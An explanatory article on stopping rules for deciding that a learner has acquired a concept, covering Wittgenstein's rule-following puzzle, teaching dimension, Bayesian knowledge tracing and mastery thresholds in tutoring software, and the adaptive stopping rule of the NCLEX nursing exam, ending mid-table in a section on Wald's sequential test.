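# Stopping Rules for Deciding That a Learner Has Acquired a Concept

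## How many checks show that a learner has a concept

A stopping rule is a criterion, fixed in advance, for when a tester has enough evidence to stop checking and give a verdict. Teachers, licensing boards, psychologists and software testers all need one, because they see a finite number of answers and have to judge an ability that also covers cases they have not tested. Often they want to know whether the learner has a particular concept, meaning a rule that sorts every possible case into those that fall under it and those that do not. The learner may be a schoolchild, a pigeon or a computer program. The decision is awkward for people who evaluate AI systems, because they would like to trust a system to apply a concept correctly to inputs quite unlike the ones they tried.

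### Wittgenstein's pupil

The best-known statement of the difficulty is in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which imagines a teacher training a pupil to write out the whole numbers in order. The pupil copies 0 to 9, then writes them unaided, and the teacher points out how the same digits recur in the units and later in the tens. Eventually the pupil continues correctly on his own, and the teacher wants to say that he has mastered the system. Wittgenstein asks how far the pupil must get before she has the right to say so, and answers, "Clearly you cannot state a limit here."

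Wittgenstein gives the reason in a later passage. The pupil has passed tests on numbers up to 1000, and the teacher asks him to keep adding 2 from there. He writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When she objects, he is baffled, because he thinks he went on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands "add 2" as the rest of us would understand "add 2 up to 1000, then 4 up to 2000, and so on."

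Every answer the pupil gave up to 1000 was right under both "add 2" and his own rule, "add 2 up to 1000, then add 4". He had a rival concept, which is a wrong concept that gives the right answer on every case checked so far. Testing him up to 2000 would have exposed it, but would not have caught a pupil who starts adding 4 after 2000. Whatever number N the teacher stops at, the answers fit "add 2 up to N, then add 4" exactly as well as they fit "add 2", so a longer test rules out some rival concepts but not all of them.

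Wittgenstein argues that even if the pupil has the algebraic formula in mind, this does not settle whether the pupil understands. People can apply a formula in more than one way, so the teacher still has to watch what the pupil does with it. He concludes that the answers alone do not determine where the teacher should stop testing, but he does not say that teachers are wrong to stop. He allows that, by the usual criteria, the pupil who passed the earlier tests has mastered the natural numbers.

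The philosopher Saul Kripke made the puzzle more precise in 1982 with an invented operation, "quus", which agrees with plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their past answers fit plus and quus equally well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, Kripke's sceptic therefore asks what fact about this person makes 125, rather than 5, the right answer to 68 + 57.

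David Lewis's reply is probably the most useful one for a tester. Lewis argued in 1983 that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas quadding means doing something different there, and that nothing in the person amounts to an intention to switch. On his view, plus is the more natural function and quus is "worse by a disjunction", so plus is the better candidate for what the person meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Boghossian objects that he can see no notion of naturalness that would cover both the properties of physical things and mathematical functions.

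Even if Lewis is right, that does not settle the tester's question. Kripke's sceptic grants us every fact about a person's mind and past behaviour and asks what the person meant, whereas a tester has only the learner's answers and wants to know what the learner will do next. Lewis also ranks the candidates by a naturalness that is the same for everybody, but Wittgenstein's pupil found it natural to change step at 1000. A tester can still use Lewis's strategy of refusing to treat every conceivable rival as a live possibility, which makes it possible to state a limit.

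### Two checks or a hundred

Suppose the concept is "37 or more", applied to the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The tester names a number, and the learner answers yes or no. How many numbers the tester has to name depends on the hypothesis class, which is the set of concepts, right or wrong, that the tester assumes the learner could have.

Suppose a learner can only have concepts of the form "k or more", or the concept that no number qualifies. With 100 numbers, there are 101 such concepts. If the learner answers "no" for 36 and "yes" for 37, the first answer rules out every threshold of 36 or lower, and the second rules out every threshold of 38 or higher and the case in which no number qualifies. Only "37 or more" is left, so the tester doesn't need to check the other 98 numbers.

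If a learner's concept could be any subset of the hundred numbers, there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible concepts, about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. Suppose the tester checks every number except 58, and the learner answers all 99 correctly. Those answers fit "37 or more" and "37 or more, but not 58" equally well, so the tester still has to ask about 58. The same reasoning applies to every other number, so the tester needs all 100 checks.

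The numbers 36 and 37 form a separating set for the threshold learner, meaning that every wrong concept in the hypothesis class gives a wrong answer on at least one of them. Learning theorists call such a set a teaching set, and some language-model researchers call a minimal one a keystone set. The name "teaching set" comes from work on teaching by example. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how few labelled examples a teacher must show so that any learner whose concept agrees with the examples ends up with exactly the right concept. A tester can use the same cases by hiding the labels and asking the learner to supply them, because each wrong concept disagrees with the right one on at least one case.

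Goldman and Kearns define the teaching dimension of a class C as the size of the smallest such set for whichever concept in the class needs the most:

$$\mathrm{TD}(C)=\max_{c\in C}\ \min_{S\ \text{separates}\ c}|S|$$

A tester needs 2 checks to show that a learner has a threshold concept on the numbers 1 to 100, but 100 checks if the concept can be any subset of those numbers. The number of rival concepts does not explain the difference. Goldman and Kearns prove this with a class made up of one concept and, for each case, a rival that differs from it on that case alone, so each check can rule out only one rival. On the numbers 1 to 100, one such class contains "37 or more" and the hundred versions of it with a single exception. This class has 101 concepts, the same number as there are thresholds, but showing that a learner has "37 or more" now takes 100 checks instead of 2.

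| What the learner might hold | Concepts in the class | Fewest checks that settle "37 or more" |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold, "k or more" | 101 | 2 (36 and 37) |
| An unbroken range, "from a to b" | 5,050 | 3 (36, 37 and 100) |
| "37 or more", with at most one exception | 101 | 100 |
| Any subset | about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 100 |

The row for ranges is a special case of another of their results. Identifying a box in d dimensions takes at most 2 + 2d examples: two opposite corners and a point just outside each face. A range is a one-dimensional box, so it needs at most four, and "37 to 100" needs only three because nothing lies beyond 100. There are fifty times as many ranges as thresholds, yet this concept takes only one more check. The number of checks depends on whether many wrong concepts fail on the same example, so that one question exposes them all, or each fails on a different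 one.

Choosing cases well can greatly reduce the number of checks needed. In *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) give the example of learning a threshold between 0 and 1. A teacher who knows the threshold can make the learner's error as small as she likes with two examples, one close on either side of it. A learner who chooses his own questions, halving the remaining interval each time, needs about 10 to get within 0.001, and one who receives random examples needs on the order of 1,000. Testers usually know the right answers, as the teacher does, so they too may need only a few cases if they also know what kinds of mistake are possible. Zhu and colleagues point out that in the classic version of the problem, the teacher knows the learner's whole hypothesis class from the start. A schoolteacher has to work out the possible mistakes from experience of how pupils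 go wrong.

Even with a complete list of rivals, finding the smallest separating set can be laborious. Goldman and Kearns show that the task is equivalent to minimum set cover, a standard problem in computer science. Each test case covers the rivals it would expose, and the tester wants the fewest cases that cover them all. The problem is NP-hard, so with a long list the tester may not be able to find the smallest set in a reasonable time. A simple procedure still does reasonably well. The tester picks the case that exposes the most rivals, crosses those off, and repeats until none are left. The resulting set is larger than the minimum by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of rivals.

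The examples so far assumed a domain of a hundred cases. Every finite domain has a separating set, as *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) notes, if only because a tester could in principle check every case. On an infinite domain, a finite set is only sometimes enough. For a threshold learner on all the whole numbers, 36 and 37 are still enough. For Wittgenstein's pupil, no finite set is enough if the hypothesis class contains "add 2 up to N, then add 4" for every N, because a test that ends at 1000 can't rule out rules that depart from "add 2" later. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) describes an infinite class that is simple by a standard measure of complexity, yet in which no concept has a finite teaching set. On this reading, whether Wittgenstein was right that one cannot state a limit depends on the hypothesis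 class.

### Errors, costs and the cases that turn up

A tester can make a premature stop, declaring the concept learned when it is not, or keep checking needlessly. Asking a threshold learner about all hundred numbers wastes 98 questions, but stopping after 36 and 37 is premature if the learner privately excludes 58. Both learners give the same answers about 36 and 37, so the tester cannot tell from those answers which error they risk making.

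Checking too long and stopping too early usually harm different people. Needless checking wastes the tester's and the learner's time, and may keep a pupil on exercises she could already do a week ago. Stopping too early harms whoever relies on the learner afterwards, such as the patients of a nurse who passed an exam she should have failed. A stopping rule that is sensible for a spelling quiz might therefore be reckless for a medical licence, even if the two learners were equally likely to be wrong.

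Real learners also slip and guess, which the arithmetic so far leaves out. Someone who answers by tossing a coin gets both 36 and 37 right one time in four. It takes seven yes-or-no questions to bring a guesser's chance of passing below 1 percent, whatever the size of the separating set. A learner who has the concept may also give a wrong answer through a lapse. Wittgenstein noticed this too. The teacher in his example wants the pupil to succeed often, not once in a hundred attempts, and Wittgenstein warns that there is no sharp line between a random mistake and a systematic one. For this reason, most stopping rules in use set a threshold on a proportion or a probability instead of requiring a perfect score on a short list.

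A tester who tolerates some error has fewer concepts to rule out. Romanik (1992), in *Approximate Testing and Learnability*, studied finite test sets that need only separate a concept from those that differ from it by more than a chosen bound. Suppose the tester accepts a learner who is wrong on up to five of the hundred numbers. With thresholds, the tester still needs two checks, but can use any number from 31 to 36 and any from 37 to 42. With arbitrary subsets, the number of checks falls only from 100 to 95.

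A learner who gets five numbers in a hundred wrong has an error rate of 5 percent only if every number comes up equally often. The distribution is how often each kind of case turns up, in testing or in use, and a distribution shift is a difference between the distribution in training or testing and the one in use. For example, a learner who holds "40 or more" when the concept is "37 or more" gets 37, 38 and 39 wrong. If the tester draws numbers evenly from 1 to 100, this learner errs 3 percent of the time and has a better than even chance of passing twenty checks without a mistake. If the numbers in use all lie between 35 and 44 and are equally common, the error rate is 30 percent, even though the learner's concept is the same.

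A tester who used a separating set and assumed the right hypothesis class doesn't need to worry about how often different cases occur, because only the correct concept survives the test, and it is correct on rare and common cases alike. This holds only within the domain. An assumption about how someone sorts the numbers from 1 to 100 gives no information about how they would sort 101, and Wittgenstein's pupil went wrong just past the tested range.

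Anyone comparing stopping rules from different fields can ask four questions about each: what evidence the tester uses, what threshold it must reach, how the tester assumes the learner can be wrong, and which cases the verdict covers. In the short test of "37 or more", the evidence is the learner's answers to 36 and 37, and both must be right. The tester assumes that the learner has some cutoff and applies it without slips or guesses. Under that assumption, the verdict covers every whole number from 1 to 100, however often each comes up. If the learner could hold any subset of those numbers, the same two right answers would support a verdict only about 36 and 37.

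## A mathematics tutor that stops at 95 percent

In mastery learning, pupils stay on a topic until they show that they have learned it. The psychologist Benjamin Bloom popularised the method in the late 1960s, though Doroudi (2020), in *Mastery Learning Heuristics and Their Hidden Models*, traces the idea back at least to the progressive education movements of the early twentieth century. A teacher using it must decide when each pupil can stop working on each topic, which is difficult for one teacher with a full classroom. Programs such as Khan Academy, Duolingo and ALEKS now make these decisions automatically.

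### How the tutor estimates what a pupil knows

Many tutoring programs use a method called Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson (1994) introduced in *Knowledge tracing* for tutoring software at Carnegie Mellon University. The software divides a subject into small skills. One algebra skill is solving an equation such as 2X = 12 by dividing both sides by the number in front of X. The software estimates the probability that a pupil knows each skill and revises the estimate after every answer. The pupil moves on when the estimate for every skill in the section reaches 0.95.

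*Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) sets out the calculation. It assumes that a pupil either knows a skill or doesn't, and never forgets it once learned. It uses four numbers for each skill, which the developers obtain in advance by fitting the model to the records of a representative group of pupils.

| Parameter | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
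| Initial knowledge, P(L<sub>0</sub>) | Chance that the pupil knows the skill before practising | 0.3 |
| Learning, P(T) | Chance that a pupil without the skill learns it at each problem | 0.1 |
| Guess, P(G) | Chance of a right answer from a pupil without the skill | 0.2 |
| Slip, P(S) | Chance of a wrong answer from a pupil with the skill | 0.1 |

After each answer, the software first applies Bayes' theorem. If P(L) is the estimate before the answer, a right answer changes it to

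$$P(L\mid \text{right})=\frac{P(L)\,(1-P(S))}{P(L)\,(1-P(S))+(1-P(L))\,P(G)}$$

and a wrong answer changes it to

$$P(L\mid \text{wrong})=\frac{P(L)\,P(S)}{P(L)\,P(S)+(1-P(L))\,(1-P(G))}$$

The second step allows for the chance that the pupil has just learned the skill by working on the problem. A licensing exam, by contrast, can treat a candidate's ability as fixed during the test.

$$P(L_{\text{new}})=P(L\mid \text{answer})+(1-P(L\mid \text{answer}))\,P(T)$$

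Suppose a pupil gets the first problem right. The first step gives 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66, and the second step raises this to about 0.69. A second right answer raises the estimate to 0.92 and a third to 0.98, so the tutor stops. If the model is correct, about 2 in every 100 pupils who get the first three problems right still lack the skill.

| Answers | Estimate after each answer |
|---|---|
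| right, right, right | 0.69, 0.92, 0.98 |
| right, right, wrong, right, right | 0.69, 0.92, 0.63, 0.90, 0.98 |
| wrong, right, right, right | 0.15, 0.49, 0.83, 0.96 |

Three answers are enough because the model makes the strong assumption that a pupil without the skill has a 0.2 chance of getting any problem right. But a pupil may have learned a rival concept, such as dividing the larger number by the smaller one, which solves 2X = 12 and 3X = 15 correctly but gives 4 instead of a quarter for 12X = 3. If the program sets only problems with whole-number answers, this pupil is right every time and the estimate climbs towards 1. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 would only add more problems that the pupil can solve with the same wrong rule.

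### Three correct answers in a row

A simpler rule is to stop when the pupil gets N answers right in a row. The ASSISTments platform uses it for some exercises, and Khan Academy used to. N is usually between 3 and 5, according to *Personalized Stopping Rules in Bayesian Adaptive Mastery Assessment* (Sapountzi, Bhulai and colleagues, 2021).

The rule involves no probabilities, but Doroudi proved that it is the optimal stopping rule for certain versions of Bayesian knowledge tracing, meaning that it gives the right amount of practice for a chosen accuracy such as 95 percent. In all of those versions, the slip probability, P(S), is zero. This is because one wrong answer resets the count to zero, however many right answers came before it, which makes sense only if a wrong answer proves that the pupil did not have the skill. In the formula for wrong answers, if the probability that the pupil had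 the skill starts above zero, it drops to zero only when P(S) is zero.

Changing only the slip in the example above, from 0.1 to 0, makes the two rules identical. Three right answers at the start now raise the estimate to 0.71, 0.93 and 0.99. A wrong answer at any point takes it to 0.10, and three right answers after that raise it to 0.42, 0.81 and 0.96. The estimate therefore passes 0.95 exactly when the pupil gets three in a row, whatever the earlier answers. With a slip of 0.1, a pupil who answers right, right, wrong, right, right passes 0.95 on the fifth answer, but would need a sixth under the three-in-a-row rule.

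Doroudi suggests that this is why counting does well in simulations where slips are rare. Pelánek, in *Conceptual Issues in Mastery Criteria*, reached a similar view from his own simulations. A well-chosen N leads to nearly the same decisions as a full probability model when answers contain little noise. Counting does worse when even skilled pupils often answer incorrectly, because resetting to zero discards all the evidence from earlier answers.

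ALEKS awards points for right answers, takes them away for wrong ones, and stops at a target score. Doroudi showed that a simplified version of this rule is also optimal for a variant of Bayesian knowledge tracing that makes no assumption about when or how pupils learn. The guarantee is weaker as a result. The designer can say that 95 percent of pupils without the skill would be given at least a chosen number of problems before passing by mistake, but not how likely a pupil who passes is to have the skill.

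### How much a pupil knows and how sure the tutor is

A pupil's estimate might stay below 0.95 because she knows only most of the topic, or because she knows all of it but hasn't answered enough questions yet. Pelánek argues that the usual criteria don't distinguish between these cases. A threshold of 0.95 means "95 percent sure that she knows it" only if knowledge is all-or-nothing. He thinks this assumption may be reasonable for a narrow skill such as adding fractions with the same denominator. However, developers often apply the model to broader topics, which pupils learn by degrees.

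He proposes a model with several levels of knowledge, where each level brings a higher chance of a right answer, and a rule with two thresholds. One threshold, T<sub>m</sub>, is the level that counts as mastery, and the other, T<sub>u</sub>, is how sure the tutor has to be that the pupil has reached it. If θ is the pupil's level, practice stops when

$$P(\theta \ge T_m)\ \ge\ T_u$$

In his example, a learner gets five of the first ten answers right, then one wrong, then eight right in a row. With mastery set at level 6 and certainty at 0.95, the probability of mastery is 0.01 after five answers, 0.26 after ten and 0.97 after nineteen, when practice stops. A Bayesian tutor using the four parameters from the earlier example, which weren't fitted to this learner, would have stopped after thirteen answers, when the learner had got only seven right.

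To compare the rules more systematically, Pelánek simulated learners who improved one level at a time, fitted Bayesian knowledge tracing to their answers, and applied the 0.95 threshold. This rule nearly always stopped before the learner had reached the mastery level. His own rule, also set at 0.95, stopped somewhat after that point, as any rule must if it waits for good evidence from noisy answers. The fitted slip parameter may help explain the early stopping. With 15 answers per learner, it was 0.31, even though learners who knew the topic seldom made mistakes. The model had no state for partial knowledge, so fitting treated many errors by half-trained learners as slips.

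The two-threshold rule had an advantage in the simulation because it used the same parameters that had generated the answers. Pelánek acknowledges this, and he doesn't expect his model to change many decisions in real programs. He found that an average of past answers that gave more weight to recent ones could often approximate the model closely. He advises keeping the two quantities separate, and he thinks a pupil's average score and number of attempts may sometimes be enough.

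A cutoff also means different things in different models. Some newer programs use neural networks to predict whether the pupil will get the next problem right. In the earlier example, even a pupil who certainly knows the skill slips one time in ten, so the chance of a right answer never exceeds 0.9, and a tutor that required 0.95 on that measure would never stop.

Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, compared six models on four educational datasets. They counted how many sequences of answers, each from one student on one skill, reached a cutoff of 0.80. On the ASSISTments data, 89 percent of sequences reached it under Bayesian knowledge tracing, after an average of only 1.4 answers, compared with 11 percent under one of the neural networks.

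Bayesian knowledge tracing was also the weakest predictor in that comparison. Given one answer that turned out right and one that turned out wrong, it assigned the higher probability to the right one only 51 to 57 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, where chance would give 50 percent. Because the model predicts so poorly, it is hard to read its 0.95 as a literal 95 percent chance.

### Pupils who never reach the threshold

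A program that stops only when a pupil succeeds will keep giving problems to a pupil who is stuck, which researchers call wheel-spinning. Bayesian knowledge tracing does not account for this, because it gives every pupil a fixed chance of learning at each problem. With the parameters above, the model predicts that only 3 percent of pupils will still lack the skill after 30 problems. A pupil who never learns, but guesses right one time in five, will eventually pass by luck. Three right answers in a row at any point are enough with those parameters, and a guesser needs about 155 problems on average to get them.

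Corbett and colleagues set a maximum number of problems for each section of their mathematics tutors because the tutors had to fit into two class periods a week. Students who mastered every skill in a section "graduated" from it, and those who reached the maximum first were "promoted." At the Pittsburgh high school site, an average of 18 percent of students graduated from each section. Most of the others, then, stopped practicing because they ran out of problems, before they had met the 0.95 rule for every skill.

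Some programs have a separate rule for giving up. Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues explain in *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds* that ALEKS suggests another topic after five wrong answers in a row. This happened on about 2 percent of the topics that students in their experiment started. A more general approach is to stop when further questions no longer change the estimate, whether it is high or low. In *Analysis of stopping criteria for Bayesian Adaptive Mastery Assessment*, Sapountzi, Bhulai and colleagues tried several such rules on simulated students. For a slow student who got only 10 percent of answers right, the rules stopped after 5 to 12 questions. The designer still has to choose how small a change must be before the program stops, and Pelánek points out that it is unclear how to set that number or what it means.

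Fewer pupils reach a stricter threshold. Meng and colleagues divided students into quarters by their earlier performance and found that the strongest quarter reached the threshold up to 3.26 times as often as the weakest. Strict thresholds therefore look more effective than they are. The pupils who pass do well afterwards partly because they were stronger to begin with, so their later scores don't show that the extra practice prepared them better.

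### Whether 0.98 is better than 0.95

The same selection problem affects a study of Rori, a chatbot that teaches school mathematics over WhatsApp in seven African countries. Each Rori lesson covers one skill and has ten practice questions. Rori had no mastery rule at the time, so students could go on to the next lesson however badly they had done. In *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues could therefore examine how students fared after finishing a lesson at any level of estimated knowledge.

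Their 2025 study covered 5,039 lessons by 543 students. They used Bayesian knowledge tracing to estimate each student's knowledge at the end of a lesson, sorted the estimates into eight bands, and looked at the student's next lesson on the same topic at the same grade level.

| Estimate at the end of one lesson | Average share of right answers in the next |
|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 53% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 59% |
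| 0.5 to 0.7 | 63% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 65% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 64% |
| 0.9 to 0.95 | 66% |
| 0.95 to 0.98 | 69% |
| 0.98 and above | 83% |

Students in the top band were 14 percentage points ahead of those in the next band, who had only just passed 0.95. The gap fell to about 4 points when Zhang and colleagues allowed for differences between students and between problems, though it was still statistically significant. Students in the top band also learned more during the next lesson, by the model's estimate. No two bands between 0.3 and 0.98 differed reliably in next-lesson accuracy, so there was no clear change at the usual threshold of 0.95. But each of those bands contained few lessons, so small differences could have been missed.

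Zhang and colleagues suggest that 0.98 may be a better threshold, because extra practice on one skill may make the next one easier to learn. They cite an earlier estimate that up to 58 percent of practice in a poorly tuned system is needless, but argue that much of it may be useful. They acknowledge that their study is correlational, so students who reach 0.98 within ten questions may just be the kind who do well in both lessons. The statistical adjustment accounts for some of this, but it can't rule out, for example, that a student was concentrating harder that week.

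A correlational study can show that estimates above 0.95 still help to predict how a student does in the next lesson. Researchers would have to assign thresholds at random to show that a student at 0.95 would do better in that lesson if the tutor made her practise until 0.98.

### What remains several weeks later

Matayoshi and colleagues, who work for ALEKS, did assign thresholds at random. In ALEKS, a right answer earns one point, or two if it directly follows another right answer, and a wrong answer generally loses one. The higher threshold is 5 points, which a student can reach with three right answers in a row. The lower one is 3 points, or two right answers in a row. From April 2023, the program assigned the higher threshold to a random 5 percent of the topics students began and the lower one to another 5 percent. It later gave students a question on a randomly chosen topic they had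 mastered. By November 2024, the researchers had 1.4 million of these delayed checks from about 806,000 students.

Soon after mastering a topic, students got between 70 and 80 percent of the questions right, but after several weeks they got about 60 percent right. The higher threshold raised that share by a little under 3 percentage points at first and by less than 2 after several weeks. Students who had begun the topic with a wrong answer gained more, over 4 points at first, but this gain also shrank with time.

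The higher threshold had only small drawbacks. Students mastered 78.9 percent of the topics they started under it, compared with 80.9 percent under the lower one, and the median time on a topic rose from 2.4 to 3.2 minutes. Part of the small benefit may be due to selection, since slightly fewer students passed the higher threshold and those who did were probably a little stronger.

Several weeks after ALEKS marked these topics as mastered, the students got about four in ten questions on them wrong. Forgetting, which Bayesian knowledge tracing doesn't model, accounts for part of that. But students were already getting more than 20 percent wrong shortly after the topics were marked as mastered. Those errors could be slips, or they could come from students who had passed too early, and the experiment can't separate the two.

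Requiring mastery at all is a different intervention from raising the threshold. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students, some of whom had to show mastery before moving on. On a test a week later, students who had both AI tutoring and the mastery requirement scored about 3 percentage points higher than those who had conventional computerised instruction, according to the education policy group FutureEd. Because the comparison changes both the tutoring and the mastery requirement, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the requirement.

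### Rules that worked only inside the tutor

Corbett and colleagues also checked their tutor's estimates against separate tests. In one study, 25 students worked through five sections of a programming tutor until the software put every skill at 0.95 or above. They averaged 88, 81 and 81 percent on three tests along the way, below the model's predictions of 94, 89 and 86 percent. These students did an average of 29 more problems than a second group, who did only the 38 required ones. The extra practice seemed to help, as 56 percent of the mastery group reached 90 percent correct, the level for an A, compared with 24 percent of the second group.

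From two follow-up studies, Corbett and colleagues concluded that some students fell short of the prediction because they had learned rules that were good enough for the tutor's problems but didn't carry over to the test. Lack of effort didn't explain the shortfall, because these students spent longer on the test than the others. Forgetting didn't explain it either, because the size of the shortfall was unrelated to how long before the test a student had covered the material. Psychologists who test children and animals often guard against such rules by making success on new items part of the criterion.

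One example they give is a rule to use whichever operator the tutor's progress display has not yet ticked. The display ticked each skill that the software rated as mastered, and the software chose problems to suit each student's remaining weaknesses, so an unticked operator was a good guess at what the next problem needed. In effect, students could get the answer from the stopping rule's own output. Further problems inside the tutor would not have exposed the students who did this, because the trick works for as long as the display is there. A separate test of factual knowledge was more revealing. The less a student knew about the programming concepts behind the exercises, the more the tutor overestimated how well that student would do, with a correlation of −0.63.

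## A nursing exam that ends when the result is clear

Nurses in the United States must pass the NCLEX before they can practise. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which owns the exam, has given it only by computer since 1994. The computer chooses each question to suit the candidate and stops when it can determine with enough confidence whether the candidate's ability is above or below the passing standard. Two candidates may therefore get different questions and a different number of them. Registered and practical nurses take separate exams, and the figures below are for registered nurses.

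### When the exam stops

According to NCSBN's *2026 NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026), every candidate has five hours, including breaks, and gets between 85 and 150 questions. After each answer, the software re-estimates the candidate's ability from all the answers so far. It then picks a question the candidate should have about a 50 percent chance of getting right, while keeping set proportions of questions on each subject. The exam can end in four ways.

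| What ends the exam | Result |
|---|---|
| From question 85 on, the software is 95 percent certain which side of the standard the candidate is on | Pass if above, fail if below |
| The candidate reaches question 150 without that certainty | Pass if the final estimate is at or above the standard |
| Time runs out after at least 85 questions | Pass if the final estimate is at or above the standard |
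| Time runs out before 85 questions | Fail |

Most candidates finish early. NCSBN's *2025 NCLEX Examination Statistics* (2026) covers about 193,000 people who trained in the US and took the exam for the first time that year. They answered an average of 103 questions. About 59 percent stopped at the minimum number of questions, 20.5 percent answered the maximum of 150, and 0.5 percent used the full five hours.

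About a fifth of these candidates therefore reached the point where the software drops the 95 percent requirement. Someone whose final estimate is exactly on the standard passes, even though her true ability is about as likely to be below it as above it. *Assessing the Unidimensionality of the NCLEX-RN* (O'Neill and Reynolds, 2005) describes the maximum-length rule as essentially a second chance for candidates who couldn't show their competence with 95 percent certainty. A licensing body that worried more about premature stops could fail everyone whose result was still undecided at question 150, but it would then turn away many competent nurses.

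### What the total score contains

To compare candidates who answered different questions, NCSBN uses a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. The Rasch model gives each candidate an ability, β, and each question a difficulty, δ, on the same scale. The chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

$$P(\text{right})=\frac{e^{\beta-\delta}}{1+e^{\beta-\delta}}$$

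Ability and difficulty are measured in logits, short for log-odds units. A candidate whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73 percent on a question one logit easier and 88 percent on one two logits easier. The passing standard is 0.00 logits, which NCSBN's board kept in April 2026.

The model resembles the threshold learner who sorts numbers by "37 or more", except that the cutoff is gradual. A candidate gets most questions well below her ability right and most questions well above it wrong. The model can represent differences in how much candidates know, but not differences in the misconceptions held by candidates of equal ability.

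Under this model, the total score on a given set of questions contains all the information the answers give about ability, which makes it what statisticians call a sufficient statistic. *Why Fuss about Statistical Sufficiency?* quotes Ronald Fisher, who wrote in 1922 that such a statistic should "summarize the whole of the relevant information supplied by the sample".

This may seem wrong at first. Suppose a candidate answers an easy question with difficulty −1 and a hard one with difficulty +1, and gets just one of them right. Surely it matters which one? To find out, we can compare the chances of the two outcomes. Both have the same denominator, so it cancels:

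$$\frac{P(\text{only the easy one right})}{P(\text{only the hard one right})}=\frac{e^{\beta-(-1)}}{e^{\beta-1}}=e^{2}\approx 7.4$$

Ability also cancels out, so among candidates who get exactly one of the two questions right, about 88 percent get the easy one, whether they are excellent nurses or poor ones. An excellent nurse rarely misses the easy question and a poor one rarely gets the hard one right, and in the model these two effects balance exactly. Once we know that the score is 1, knowing which question was answered correctly adds no information about ability.

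The argument works for any number of questions. The probability of a pattern of answers has one factor of e<sup>β</sup> for each right answer and a denominator that is the same for every pattern. Ability therefore affects the relative probabilities of two patterns only if they have different numbers of right answers.

Wright (1989), in *Dichotomous Rasch Model derived from Counting Right Answers*, shows that the reverse is also true, so the total contains all the information only if the questions follow the Rasch model. In models where some questions distinguish strong from weak candidates more sharply than others, or where candidates can guess, the pattern of answers matters as well. Zwitser and Maris (2025), in *Ordering Individuals with Sum Scores*, see this as a matter of accountability. They argue that if an examiner reports only the number of right answers, that number should lead to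 the same conclusions as the complete record.

In an adaptive exam, the number of correct answers is informative only when the software combines it with the difficulty of the questions. Strong and weak candidates both get about half right, because the software gives the strong ones harder questions. In the 2004 data that O'Neill and Reynolds analysed, candidates answered an average of 108 scored questions and got 55 right.

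### Three out of five and 51 out of 85

A sufficient statistic doesn't have to be sufficient in the everyday sense of providing enough evidence to decide. Suppose every question has a difficulty of 0.00, and one candidate gets 3 questions right out of 5 while another gets 51 right out of 85. Both have 60 percent right, so the model gives both the same estimated ability, about 0.41 logits above the passing standard. Each total is a sufficient statistic for its own set of answers.

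The standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the true value, is 0.91 logits for the first candidate and 0.22 for the second. The first estimate is less than half a standard error above the passing standard, so a failing candidate could easily have produced it. The second is 1.8 standard errors above it.

In 2005, according to O'Neill and Reynolds, the exam's "95 percent" required the estimate to be more than 1.67 standard errors from the passing standard. The candidate with 51 out of 85 would have passed under that rule, and the one with 3 out of 5 would have needed more questions.

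A formula shows how the error shrinks. If a candidate's chance of getting a question right is p, the question contributes p(1 − p) to the precision of the estimate:

$$\text{standard error}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum p(1-p)}}$$

The contribution is largest, at a quarter, when p is one half. If the candidate has an even chance on every question, the contributions from n questions add up to n/4, and the standard error is 2/√n.

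| Questions | Standard error (logits) | Distance from the standard needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 85 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 150 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 250 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

The last row provides a check against real data. In 2004, candidates could answer up to 250 scored questions, and the smallest standard error O'Neill and Reynolds report is 0.13.

The formula also explains why the software avoids easy questions. If a candidate has a 90 percent chance of answering each question correctly, each contributes only 0.09, and she would need about 236 of them to match the precision of 85 well-chosen ones. Even with ideal questions, halving the error takes four times as many, which is why some candidates' results are still undecided after 150 questions.

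These figures are slightly optimistic for today's exam. Some questions are unscored because NCSBN is still measuring their difficulty. If 15 are unscored, as in 2004, only 70 of the first 85 count and the standard error is 0.24. The exam now also gives partial credit on some questions, so the right-or-wrong model has to be extended and 2/√n is only an approximation.

### Wald's test

An examiner who only needs to pass or fail a candidate doesn't have to estimate the candidate's ability. The statistician Abraham Wald described an alternative in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), originally for checking whether enough of a factory's products met their specifications. The examiner chooses two hypotheses and, after each answer, calculates how many times more likely the answers so far are under the first than under the second. She stops when this ratio is large enough to accept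 the first hypothesis or small enough to accept the second.

Suppose a learner who has mastered a topic gets 80 percent of questions right, one who hasn't gets 60 percent right, and the examiner accepts a 5 percent chance of error each way. A right answer multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.8/0.6, or 4/3, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.2/0.4, or 1/2. Under Wald's limits for these error rates, the learner passes when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, and fails when it falls to 0.05/0.95, or 1/19.

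Ten right answers in a row give a ratio of 17.8, just short of the passing threshold. The eleventh raises it to 23.7, so 11 straight right answers are enough to pass. Five straight wrong answers are enough to fail. A learner who makes mistakes can still pass, but needs more right answers to make up for them.

| Wrong answers so far | Right answers needed to pass | Total questions |
|---|---|---|
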